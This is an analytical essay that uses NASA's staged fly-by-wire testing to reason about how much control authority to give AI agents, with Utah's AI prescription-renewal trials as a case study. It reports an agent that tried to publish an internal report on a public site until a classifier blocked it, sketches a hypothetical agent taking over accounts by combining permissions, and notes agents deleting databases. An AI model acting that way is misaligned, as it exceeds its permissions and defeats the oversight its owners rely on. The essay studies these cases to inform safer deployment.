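# Giving AI agents control in stages: what the move to fly-by-wire in aviation suggests about evidence

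## Control authority, fly-by-wire and AI agents: the basic ideas

In fly-by-wire, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces, the movable panels on the wings and tail that steer an aircraft. It replaced the cables and rods that had connected the stick to those surfaces since the early days of flying. Aircraft makers adopted it in steps between the 1950s and the 1990s, with trials, spare channels and backups.

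People who build and use AI agents now face a similar decision. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as software, accounts or machines. Some agents prepare work for a person to check, while others issue the refund or change the live system themselves. The aviation record may help people decide how much control to give agents and on what evidence, though the comparison has weak points. One of them concerns what a flight-control computer does.

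### From cables to computers

In a light aircraft, cables, pulleys and push rods connect the stick to the control surfaces, and the pilot's arm supplies all the force. When the pilot pulls the stick back, the linkage tilts up the trailing edge of the elevator, the hinged panel at the back of the tail. The air then presses the tail down and the nose rises, according to *Flight Controls*, a chapter in the handbook for pilots from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

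That arrangement fails on big, fast aircraft, because no pilot is strong enough to move a heavy surface against a 500-knot airflow. Designers therefore added hydraulics, which *Computers Take Flight* (Tomayko, 2000), a history of NASA's fly-by-wire project, likens to the power steering in a large car. The stick still moved a cable, but the cable now worked a valve, and pressurized fluid pushed the surface. Pilots could no longer feel the air through the stick, so designers added devices that imitated the feel. As before, a given stick position produced a given surface position.

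In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the position of the stick need not fix the position of the control surfaces. A sensor measures how far the pilot has moved the stick, or how hard the pilot is pushing it, and sends the measurement to a computer. The computer applies a control law, a formula that turns the pilot's input into a command for a control surface. An actuator, usually a hydraulic ram, moves the surface to match. Gyroscopes and other sensors then measure the aircraft's response, and the computer uses those measurements in its next calculation. This feedback lets the pilot use the stick to command a motion of the aircraft, while the computer calculates the surface positions that produce it.

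### One stick movement in the F-8

The aircraft in Tomayko's history was an F-8, a Navy fighter from which NASA engineers removed all the mechanical controls. They installed a guidance computer from the Apollo Moon program, with a simpler analog electronic system as backup, and the test pilot Gary Krier first flew the modified aircraft on May 25, 1972. The F-8's pitch control (nose up, nose down) allows a clear before-and-after comparison. Deets, one of the NASA engineers on the project, writes in *Design and Development Experience with a Digital Fly-by-Wire Control System* that the original airplane had a simple direct linkage in pitch, with no automatic help. The whole horizontal stabilizer pivots to control pitch, so the F-8 has no separate elevator.

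The pilot could move the stick 5.9 inches back and 4.35 inches forward. Transformers turned this movement into a voltage, which was 3 volts when the stick was pulled all the way back, and a converter turned the voltage into a number that the computer could use.

The software first applied a dead band, a small range of stick travel that has no effect. Mechanical controls develop one as their cables stretch with age, but the F-8 engineers had to add it deliberately. Without it, the stabilizer would have followed every tremor of the pilot's hand, and the pilot would have made the airplane oscillate by trying to damp the resulting motion. The engineers found the right width by trial and error.

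The software then multiplied the remaining stick travel by the gearing, which fixes how many degrees of surface movement the pilot gets for each inch. Gearing need not be constant. In roll, the engineers bent the relation into a curve, so that large stick movements did not throw the airplane about more violently than the pilot or the structure could stand. Last came trim, a steady offset that the pilot sets with a button on the stick and that saves holding the stick against a constant pressure. Put together:

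surface command = gearing × (stick travel − dead band) + trim

In Tomayko's example, the dead band is 1 inch, the gearing is nominal and the trim is 2 degrees nose-up. The computer's command is 7.3 degrees, of which 2 come from the trim. The other 5.3 come from the stick's travel beyond the first inch, multiplied by the gearing.

The computer sent a voltage representing 7.3 degrees to a secondary actuator. This hydraulic device worked the valve of the F-8's original power actuator, which moved the stabilizer. The cycle repeated every 30 milliseconds. In early ground tests, the jumps between successive commands made the actuators vibrate badly, so the engineers smoothed the commands in software.

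That formula has no feedback. It describes the F-8's simplest setting, the direct mode, which did roughly what the old linkage had done. In the next mode up, as Deets describes it, the computer also used the airplane's measured pitch rate to steady it. In the most advanced pitch mode, the computer used a blend of pitch rate and the acceleration that presses a pilot into the seat. The pilot chose the mode by pressing a button.

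### Authority, capability and advice

Control authority is the power to make something happen without another party's consent to that particular act. Deets calls the F-8's digital system "full authority", meaning that it could move the aircraft's control surfaces through their full range, so a fault in it could have been dangerous. The pilot moved the stick and chose the mode, but did not approve each of the 33 commands the system issued every second.

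Control authority is different from capability, which is what a system can do. The F-8's computer had 2,048 words of working memory and took 46.8 microseconds to multiply two numbers, yet it had full authority over a supersonic fighter. A present-day language model is far more capable, but if it only answers questions in a chat window, it has no control authority. It can only propose, and somebody still has to act on its advice, although a person who accepts every suggestion has handed over a good deal of control in practice.

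An AI agent's control authority depends on both its action space and its autonomy, which Stein (2026) distinguishes in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute. The action space is the set of things the agent's tools allow it to do. Autonomy depends on how far the agent's configuration lets it proceed without a person's direction. An agent whose only tool reads a database cannot delete anything, however much autonomy it has. If an agent has a tool that can delete records but its owner must approve each call, it can only propose deletions.

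Published scales of autonomy tend to give the whole agent one grade. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale that runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight or control. A single grade is too coarse for this report because the same agent often has authority over one kind of act and not another. For example, some browser agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 deployed products, move around websites freely and stop for confirmation only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

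How much control authority matters depends on the action. An action is consequential if an error would cause the loss of life, health, large sums of money or essential services, or could not be undone. In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted to know whether they could reverse an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened.

An agent's authority depends on the permissions it holds, whatever its owner intended. An agent that drafts an email for the user to send has no direct control, but one that deletes a database does. Stein notes that agents in live use have deleted databases by mistake, and that they could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions. Presumably nobody meant to give them that power.

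In other cases, whether an agent advises or has direct control depends on who takes the last step. An agent that proposes a code change for a colleague to merge is advising. If it merges the change itself once the automated tests pass, it has direct control, and where merging triggers a release, that control extends to the software customers are using. A firm might let an agent pay small refund claims and pass larger ones to a clerk, which gives the agent authority over only the small ones. An agent may prepare a drug renewal for a doctor to sign, or send it straight to the pharmacy. It may recommend that a grid operator throw a switch, or operate the switch itself. Drug renewals and grid switching are clearly consequential. A single refund usually isn't, and a code change might be, depending on what the code runs.

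### How the parts correspond

| In the aircraft | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Pilot | User |
| Stick movement | Instruction |
| Control law | Model |
| Sensors and feedback | Tools that read, and the results they return |
| Actuator | Tool access |
| Control surface | Account, codebase, database or machine |

The match between control law and model is the weak one, because a fly-by-wire computer carries out the pilot's command, while an agent also chooses the means. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes a case from inside the company in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automated check stopped it. The F-8's pitch formula could not have switched to another method like this, because the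 engineers had fixed its terms in advance. Since an agent can choose its means, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user asked for.

### How much control agents have in late 2026

Agents' tools can do more than they used to. Stein tracked 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, rather than read or analyze it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Download counts don't show how often agents called the tools or who had to approve the calls. Some products need no approval while they run. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists six business platforms, out of its 30 products, whose agents often start on a trigger such as a new email and finish with no human involvement.

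Developers' own usage data are more relevant to the question of consent. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic classified about a million tool calls by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls in the sample, though some may have been simulated, because Anthropic could not always tell simulated actions from live ones. The data also cover only one developer, Claude did the classifying, and customers may have had people checking the results where Anthropic could not see them.

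Human approval can also be a formality. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes an earlier default under which Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing code or systems. Anthropic reports that by the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of these requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. Since August 14, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans has been an automated classifier that reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones.

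Anthropic supports the change with a trial of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the product. The testers also worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, so engineers guarding their own systems may do better. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its February data also suggest that users may be more attentive than the trial implies. Experienced users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had stopped vetting each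 step and seem to have been watching the work instead.

Under the definition above, an agent that a classifier can veto still has control authority within the limits the classifier sets, because no person approves its actions. The F-8's software similarly checked that each surface command was plausible before sending it on, and Deets still called the system full authority.

Businesses appear to have grown warier of letting agents act on automated checks alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on an August survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 56% either allowed some changes to live systems on automated evaluation alone or were working to allow them within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%.

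The August survey had only 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and VentureBeat's samples were not random. Each month it surveyed a separate group of self-selected readers and panel members, and the August group included more people with the final say on AI purchases. The drop also appears among those purchasers alone, from 88% to 61%, so the changed mix can't fully explain it. The direction is probably right for this readership, but the exact size of the drop is less reliable. A more useful figure for what agents may do today is 32%, the share that already allowed such changes in August, and then only for specific low-risk agents or changes.

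Other surveys report higher figures. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every agent action. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI can act on its own. Yet Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 technology workers which found that most organizations still limit agents' autonomy. These findings can all be true, since a firm may let an agent sort support tickets without approval and still forbid it to touch a live system.

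Spending records give indirect evidence of how much AI works unsupervised. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from the business-payments company Ramp. Sunday's share of weekly AI use by businesses fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Kharazian infers that employees still start and supervise most AI use. A reader objected that work also arrives on weekdays, so an agent closing tickets with nobody watching would show the same pattern. The objection seems right, so the Ramp figures are compatible with a fair amount of unsupervised work.

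Most of the usage data also come from software. It made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample, and 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads in Stein's, though Stein found fast growth in tools for financial transactions. Neither dataset has a usable figure for how often agents renew prescriptions or switch power lines without a person's approval.

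## Giving authority in steps

Giving a computer control of an aircraft involves at least three decisions: how much of the control surfaces' movement the computer may command, in which conditions, and what will take over if it fails. Engineers can change any one of these without changing the other two.

A yaw damper is an example of limited command. It moves the rudder to reduce an aircraft's tendency to swing from side to side, and designers usually confine it to a small part of the rudder's travel. If it fails and pushes the rudder to that limit, the pilot can still counter it. The F-8's full-authority computer had no such limit.

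Authority can be limited to certain conditions, such as speed, height and weather. Regulators approve landings in poor visibility by category, so they may approve an automatic landing system for mist but not for dense fog. The system has the same command over the flight control surfaces in both, but in dense fog the pilots have less chance of seeing that it has gone wrong.

Removing a fallback, whether it is a set of cables, a second computer or a person, means that a failure the crew would once have survived could be fatal, even though the main system gains no new powers. Engineers therefore have reason to ask for more evidence before removing the cables than before switching the computer on. A thousand flights in clear weather with the cables connected would be weak evidence that the aircraft could fly safely in fog without them.

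### Phase I of the F-8 program

In some respects the F-8 program was not gradual. NASA's collected papers on the project (1975) report that Phase I began in January 1971 and that five contractors helped prepare the system for flight over the next 15 months. The engineers gave all of the flight control to a single digital computer because that was the most direct way to find out whether digital fly-by-wire worked. If the computer failed, the pilot had only the analog backup.

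The engineers chose the Apollo computer partly to save time and money. It had also averaged 70,000 hours before a failure, and they thought this record outweighed its shortcomings.

The researchers left out the cables deliberately. With no mechanical system to return to, they had to show that their design and test methods were good enough before anyone took off. Calvin Jarvis, who wrote NASA's overview of the project, adds in the foreword to Tomayko's history that flying without a mechanical backup helped keep them working on the right problems.

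The team limited the risk through Krier's preparation and the conditions of the flight. According to Tomayko, Krier had spent over 200 hours in a ground simulator. He had also practiced in an ordinary F-8 until he was convinced that he could land on a dry lakebed with only engine power and the rudder. On the day of the flight, the sky was clear and the wind was light. Krier took off in the opposite direction from usual so that, if something went wrong, he could land straight ahead on the thousands of feet of empty lakebed beyond the runway. The digital system flew both the takeoff and the landing because nobody wanted to try the backup for the first time close to the ground.

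By November 1973 the airplane had flown 42 times, for a total of 58 hours. The digital system never failed in flight, so the pilots flew on the analog backup for about 14 of those hours to evaluate it. Toward the end, pilots from other projects also flew the airplane.

Phase I showed that a digital system could fly an airplane, but 58 hours were far too few to establish its reliability. A computer that failed once every 100 hours on average would have had about a 64% chance of running for the 44 digital hours without failing. Confidence in the hardware must have come mainly from the Apollo record and ground tests.

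The F-8's computer had full control from the first takeoff, with no mechanical cables as a backup, while the team limited the conditions in which the airplane flew. This was reasonable for one research airplane with a test pilot on board and a lakebed to land on, but an airline could not have done the same.

NASA's plan for Phase II was more gradual. Three newer computers would replace the Apollo machine, but the analog backup and several other parts would stay, and the first control laws flown would resemble those of Phase I. The engineers would wait until later to try control laws with new functions, such as softening the effect of gusts or flying the airplane with less natural stability.

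The engineers also planned a way to test an unproven control law in flight. The pilot would select a test mode that radioed the stick signals to a computer on the ground. That computer would calculate the surface commands and radio them back, and built-in checks would look for unreasonable ones. The new control law would actually control the airplane, but only while the pilot kept the test mode on, and the engineers would not have to change the proven software on board.

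A fallback can also be limited to one stage. The designers of the Space Shuttle, whose computers NASA was to try out on the F-8, planned for the orbiter to carry a separately built digital backup during its first horizontal flight tests.

### From one research airplane to airliners

The F-8 was the first airplane to fly with a digital fly-by-wire system as its main control and no mechanical backup. Analog electronic control was older, and Tomayko traces the type used in the F-8's backup to the German engineers who built the V-2 rocket in the Second World War.

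Tomayko writes that within ten years of Krier's flight, designers of military aircraft were using only digital controls. Commercial builders were more reluctant, and the F-8 engineers used technical papers and industry workshops to pass on their confidence. Within the same ten years, Airbus designed the A320, the first airliner with digital flight controls, and it later used the same control system in all its new models. Boeing followed with the 777, whose digital system had a more conventional design.

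The airliners gained mostly know-how from the F-8. Jarvis lists techniques that work and techniques that do not, along with credible evidence that a digital system could tolerate real faults and keep working. The A320 had its own computers and control laws, so the F-8's flight hours could not count as evidence that the A320 was reliable. Similarly, a firm that has had a good year with one AI agent has learned something about how to introduce agents, but rather less about whether the next one will be safe.

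### Prescription renewals in Utah

A trial in Utah applies staged authority to a consequential action. In October 2025 the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, that lets the company's AI system renew prescriptions under a temporary exception to state rules. The agreement's text, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), limits the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs a clinician has already prescribed. The system cannot start a patient on a drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. There were 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

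A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with the patient's record in Surescripts, a prescription database, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent lab tests, and applies clinical guidelines. It recommends renewal if the case fits the guidelines, and hands the case to a doctor if it is complex or raises a safety concern. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can send it back to a doctor.

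The agreement set out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would review every renewal before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would review every decision afterwards. From then on, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The system therefore has no control authority until the second phase, when doctors can still spot a pattern of errors but the patient may already have the pills.

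The state later changed how it counts the 250 prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of drugs now moves to the next stage separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. Fortune (2026) already described a count per drug category in January.

This was an improvement because, under the original rule, most of the first 250 patients could have been taking blood-pressure pills, and the system would then have been free to renew blood thinners even if it had almost no record with them. If the groups follow the classes in the agreement's drug list, there are at least nine, so doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group reached the next stage. The state also took two drugs off the list, the headache drug butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

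#### The first results

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result. Without that review, for every 100 requests, the system would have sent the pharmacy about six renewals that a doctor wanted to look into further. The system passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, who judged 31% of those handovers overly cautious.

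A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the recommended renewals. This method favors the system somewhat, because the second doctor didn't review the cases the first had approved and might have objected to some of them.

The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. Utah has since started an independent review. The state's slides for the medical licensing board, in *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

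After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, though the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Because doctors approved every renewal, the absence of serious incidents is unsurprising and provides little evidence about how the system would perform alone.

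The medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the trial had launched. In April 2026 it asked for an immediate suspension, arguing that a renewal calls for a fresh clinical judgment. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, and the trial continued. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but the state will not be able to give it in the second.

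The trial was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare reported the results. Its initial term ended in October 2026, and any continuation needed a new decision by the state. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it would check a 10% sample in the second phase, but under the signed agreement, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients. Checking only 10% would leave about 900 of those patients' renewals unchecked, so the state should resolve the discrepancy before the system acts alone.

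#### Different thresholds for different powers

Utah has since approved similar trials by other companies, with different conditions for moving past the first phase. A "hard stop" in the table is a rule that makes the system block a case or hand it to a person, for example when the patient is pregnant.

| Company | What the AI may do | Review before a prescription goes out | Condition for moving on |
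|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | One doctor, for 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Good results on agreed measures, and state approval |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | One doctor, for the first 250 requests | Over 98% agreement |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe skin treatments | Two doctors, for every prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |

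The Utah Department of Commerce also requires Legion to reach more than 99% agreement over its next 1,000 requests. Doctronic's signed agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark for them. If the two companies count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of Legion's 98% threshold, and its 97% would also miss it. The gap may partly reflect how high that threshold is. If Utah's doctors agree with each other no more often than they agree with Doctronic's system, a doctor might not meet it either.

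Nolla's system has the most power of the three, since it can begin a treatment, yet its agreement threshold is lower than Legion's. The state compensates by requiring two doctors to approve each prescription, holding the system back after a single missed hard stop, and permitting only low-risk treatments applied to the skin. A serious adverse event returns the system to full review by doctors, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. The office writes that a missed benchmark "stops the advance", but there also needs to be a way to return an agent to an earlier stage after it has advanced.

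### How firms limit what agents may do

Utah's trials would be hard to place on a single scale of autonomy, because they differ in how much power they give the system, which patients it may treat and who checks it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, had the same difficulty when they interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. Two of the researchers had earlier proposed a five-level ladder for autonomous software engineering, but the team used eight dimensions instead because an organization could be far along in one respect and not in another.

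The dimensions include the scope of an agent's authority, how the organization tests and contains the system, and how people oversee it. A higher level is not necessarily better. Bosch and colleagues argue that danger arises when authority outgrows the arrangements that support it, and that heavy controls on a weak agent create needless friction. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test.

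Only six of the 18 interviewees worked in safety-critical or regulated fields, and many of the interviews concern AI that helps to write software, so the study cannot show what such firms do in general. It does describe several ways to limit an agent. At a retail bank, the model makes suggestions and a person approves them. An architect of defense surveillance systems keeps factual data in a separate, predictable layer, so that the language model can change an answer's wording but should not change the facts. An architect of driver-assistance systems, whose target is one failure in 100 million hours, thinks that methods for showing that AI is that safe do not yet exist, except for very limited uses. That architect's team plans to gather evidence over the next four or five software releases.

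A developer of crew-planning software for airlines found AI most useful where feedback comes quickly. When a disruption forces an airline to reassign its crews, planners can see within seconds whether a solution works, whereas a mistake in a monthly plan takes weeks to show. By that standard, it is hard to hand over authority for prescription renewals, because a patient who needed a different dose may feel no effect for months. This is presumably why Utah relies on doctors' opinions of each decision instead of waiting for outcomes.

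One case involved a $5 million underwater vehicle. A consultant told the researchers that customers in the energy industry wanted a vehicle that would carry out a whole mission at the press of a button, and that engineers had to break this request into about 250 parts and prove each one. The engineers once extended the vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. After the third obstacle, it went off course and triggered its own emergency cutoff.

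This is one person's recollection, but it shows why the three lines of growth are worth keeping separate. The engineers had let the vehicle do more on its own without the evidence to support it. But they were still testing it in a controlled environment and had left the cutoff in place, so what could have been a loss was only a failed test.

### When small permissions add up

The vehicle's engineers at least chose to extend its autonomy. Staged authority has more trouble with control that builds up without anyone choosing it.

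Suppose a firm lets an agent read a manager's email to summarize it. A few months later, the firm lets the same agent fill in forms on websites to book travel. Many online services reset a forgotten password by emailing a link, so the agent can now request a reset, open the email and take over any account that is tied to that mailbox and lacks a second check. That could include the payroll system, even though nobody at the firm decided to give the agent access to it. A reviewer who looked at each permission separately could have approved both without making an obvious mistake.

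An aircraft has a small number of control surfaces, each with a limited range, so engineers know what full authority amounts to before they grant any of it. An AI agent's tools set no such limit, because the agent may be able to do far more with two tools together than the sum of what it can do with each alone.

Human approval can also fade gradually. In Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, experienced users approved everything automatically about twice as often as newcomers. This suggests that people hand over more control as they grow used to an agent, some of them probably without deliberately deciding to.

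Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, sees a similar danger in Utah. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, she warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted AI tool with less scrutiny than at the start. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she adds that approving one AI deployment soon leads to much more AI in health care than anyone first had in mind.

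The pressure to expand is clear. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that they hope to move on to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, and told Fierce Healthcare that they want to add drugs to the list. They have also talked to regulators in Arizona. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state announced trials in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The state's slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals. Officials could approve many of these, each on its merits, and find that AI systems had taken over much of the state's routine prescribing without anyone having proposed that overall change.

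Utah has some protection against this. Each agreement covers one company and one set of tasks, and needs the signature of the agency that regulates the field. It also expires unless the state extends it, whereas a permission on a company's computer system can last until somebody remembers to remove it. The office must report every year to the legislature on the agreements in place, so at least one body sees the full list.

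A list of agreements won't show how they combine. One patient might renew a blood-pressure drug through Doctronic and an antidepressant through Legion, without any doctor necessarily considering the two together. Utah reduces that risk by limiting refills of each drug before the patient must see a clinician. Doctronic's system also has to ask about the patient's other drugs.

In the F-8 program, one team was responsible for the whole system. Tomayko notes that NASA's engineers chose to integrate it themselves instead of giving that job to a main contractor. They set the requirements for how the five companies' parts would connect, so they could notice when a change in one part affected another. An organization could similarly make one person responsible for everything an agent can do, and have that person judge each new permission against all the existing ones. Giving every permission an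 expiry date would also help, because permissions would then not accumulate just because nobody removed them.

That works only while the list is short. Twenty tools make 190 possible pairs, and an agent can chain more than two. For an agent with many tools, it is probably more practical to forbid particular combinations, such as access to a mailbox together with unrestricted use of web forms, or to divide the work among several agents with separate accounts. But if those agents can send each other messages, they may be able to recreate the combinations their owner meant to prevent.

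## Shadow operation: running the system without letting it act

An organization can try out a system on real work before giving it any control authority. In shadow operation, the system receives live inputs and produces outputs as usual, but the outputs go into a record and nobody carries them out. Someone later compares the record with what the people in charge did, or with how things turned out. A bad output should therefore harm no one, which makes shadow operation a natural first step. It is easy to confuse with three other arrangements:

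| Arrangement | Source of the inputs | What happens to the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A model of the world | They change the model |
| Shadow operation | The real world | They go into a record |
| Advice | The real world | A person sees them and decides |
| Supervised trial | The real world | They take effect while a person approves or watches |

Advice differs from shadow operation because it changes what people do. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers a program that advised clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2024. Physicians who reviewed 1,469 visits found harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. A shadow trial could have found the harmful recommendations, but not how many would end up in the notes, because no clinician would have seen the advice. It would also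 have missed the benefit in 118 visits, where the final notes no longer contained a risk that had been in the clinician's first version.

### The Iron Bird

The F-8 engineers began with simulation. Krier spent over 200 hours in the Iron Bird, a ground simulator made from a real F-8 airframe in a hangar, with the same kind of computer and software as the airplane that flew. Tomayko writes that technicians converted the Iron Bird alongside the flying airplane and kept their work on it slightly ahead, so they ran into many of the problems there first.

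The Iron Bird had its computer by the end of September 1971, eight months before the first flight. The timing mattered because the Apollo computer kept its main program in factory-made permanent memory, and nobody could edit the program once that memory was made. The engineers therefore wanted to run the program on real hardware before ordering the memory. They could still adjust up to 105 values before each flight by loading a tape, and project rules required them to check every tape in the Iron Bird.

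In the Iron Bird simulator, the pilot and the computer controlled the simulated airplane, so if the pilot overcorrected, it swung too far and the pilot had to deal with the result. That cannot happen in shadow operation. But a simulator is only as accurate as its model of the aircraft. When Krier tried a new side-mounted stick in flight, the airplane behaved better in roll than he had expected from the Iron Bird, though other surprises were unpleasant.

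### Shuttle software aboard the F-8

In the spring of 1977, NASA was preparing to test landings of *Enterprise*, a Space Shuttle prototype that had no engines and so would get only one try at each landing. NASA loaded a test package of the Shuttle's backup flight software onto the F-8's new Shuttle-type computers, where it ran in parallel with the software that was flying the airplane. The pilot typed a code to switch the radio link to the Shuttle package so engineers on the ground could record what it was doing.

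Krier and the project's second pilot, McMurtry, made eight of these flights between March 18 and April 15. On the first, McMurtry imitated the Shuttle's steep approach six times by cutting the power and opening the speed brake. The flights exposed the package to real sensors, vibration and timing, but they could not show whether it would land a Shuttle, because it was not controlling anything and the F-8 was a different aircraft.

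Kenneth Szalai, the lead research engineer, found that the package's program restarted during one of its preflight tests. He compared the tape with the printed code and found two places where they differed, although the tape had passed several layers of checks. A proper correction would have taken days. Szalai argued that the team could safely skip the test because other tests covered the same sensors. The laboratory that wrote the software agreed in a one-paragraph fax, almost as the airplane was taxiing out.

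He had to make that argument because the package was running alongside software that a pilot's life depended on. A system in shadow can do harm without acting if it shares equipment with the live one. For example, an AI agent on trial could slow down a hospital's records system by sending it too many queries.

The F-8 team used the same arrangement for later experiments. In October 1978, Krier made two flights with a new control law in monitor mode, before five flights that tested different versions of it. From 1979, the airplane also carried a program that worked out which of two disagreeing sensors had failed. Its conclusions did not affect the controls, so the engineers could compare them with what had happened to the sensors. Because real failures were rare, the software could also create artificial ones. The flights showed that readings from two of the gyroscope types were hard to interpret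 when the airplane rolled quickly, so the engineers removed those readings from the calculation.

### Pilot-induced oscillation

A pilot-induced oscillation can begin when an aircraft responds late. The pilot moves the stick, sees nothing happen and moves it further. The aircraft then responds to both movements and overshoots. The pilot reverses the stick, but the reversal also takes effect late, and the swings may grow. This usually happens only when the pilot is making tight, urgent corrections, as in a landing.

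Krier noticed no such tendency on the F-8's first flight, but it appeared as he flew higher and faster. In August 1972, he tried to fly in formation with another jet and had to stop an oscillation in roll. After another attempt in September, engineers estimated that the airplane responded 280 milliseconds after the stick moved. The digital system accounted for 105 of those milliseconds.

McMurtry first flew the airplane that same month, after six hours of classes and 27 hours in the simulator. The rudder responded less than he was used to, and the airplane began to rock from side to side as it left the ground. He stopped the rocking, then stopped it again when it came back. He came close to another oscillation on landing.

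More simulator time might not have prevented McMurtry's difficulties, since Krier, who had worked on the project from the beginning, had oscillations too. But McMurtry's difficulties suggest that Krier's skill had hidden some of the system's faults. The engineers concluded that they had to improve the handling until a pilot could step into the airplane as easily as into a conventional one. By late 1973, they had fixed nearly all the known problems, and four new pilots flew it successfully. A company that tries out an AI agent with its keenest engineers may likewise fail to see some of the agent's faults.

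The aeronautical engineer Duane McRuer told an interviewer in 1995 that pilots had experienced these oscillations in early tests of every fly-by-wire system. This is one expert's recollection, but the Shuttle fits it. On October 26, 1977, the astronaut Fred Haise was landing *Enterprise* when it bounced, pitched and rolled from side to side until it had lost enough speed to stay down. The controls took 200 to 300 milliseconds to respond. Thousands of hours of simulation had not revealed the problem, because pilots in a simulator were not under the same pressure to correct quickly.

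NASA then asked the F-8 team how much delay a pilot could tolerate. In April 1978, four pilots flew dozens of fast approaches while the software added delays of various lengths. McMurtry was surprised by how well he could adapt. John Manke, flying at 265 knots with an extra 100 milliseconds of delay, nearly hit the runway nose first, and the aircraft swung more than five times before he recovered. The flights helped NASA set limits on the Shuttle's timing, and the F-8 engineers developed a filter that went into the Shuttle's software before its first launch.

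A shadow run could have measured the delay, but it could not have shown how a pilot would react to it. People who supervise AI agents could also overcorrect when their instructions take effect late. For example, a manager might tell a purchasing agent to order less, see no change in the next delivery, repeat the instruction and end up with empty shelves.

### Hiding the display, then showing it

TCAS, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, moved from shadow operation to giving advice in two separate trials. It tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders and tells the pilots to climb or descend if one comes too close. Some earlier systems had worked well in staged encounters, but according to an FAA booklet on TCAS, the agency and the airlines decided those systems would give too many needless alarms in the crowded air around airports.

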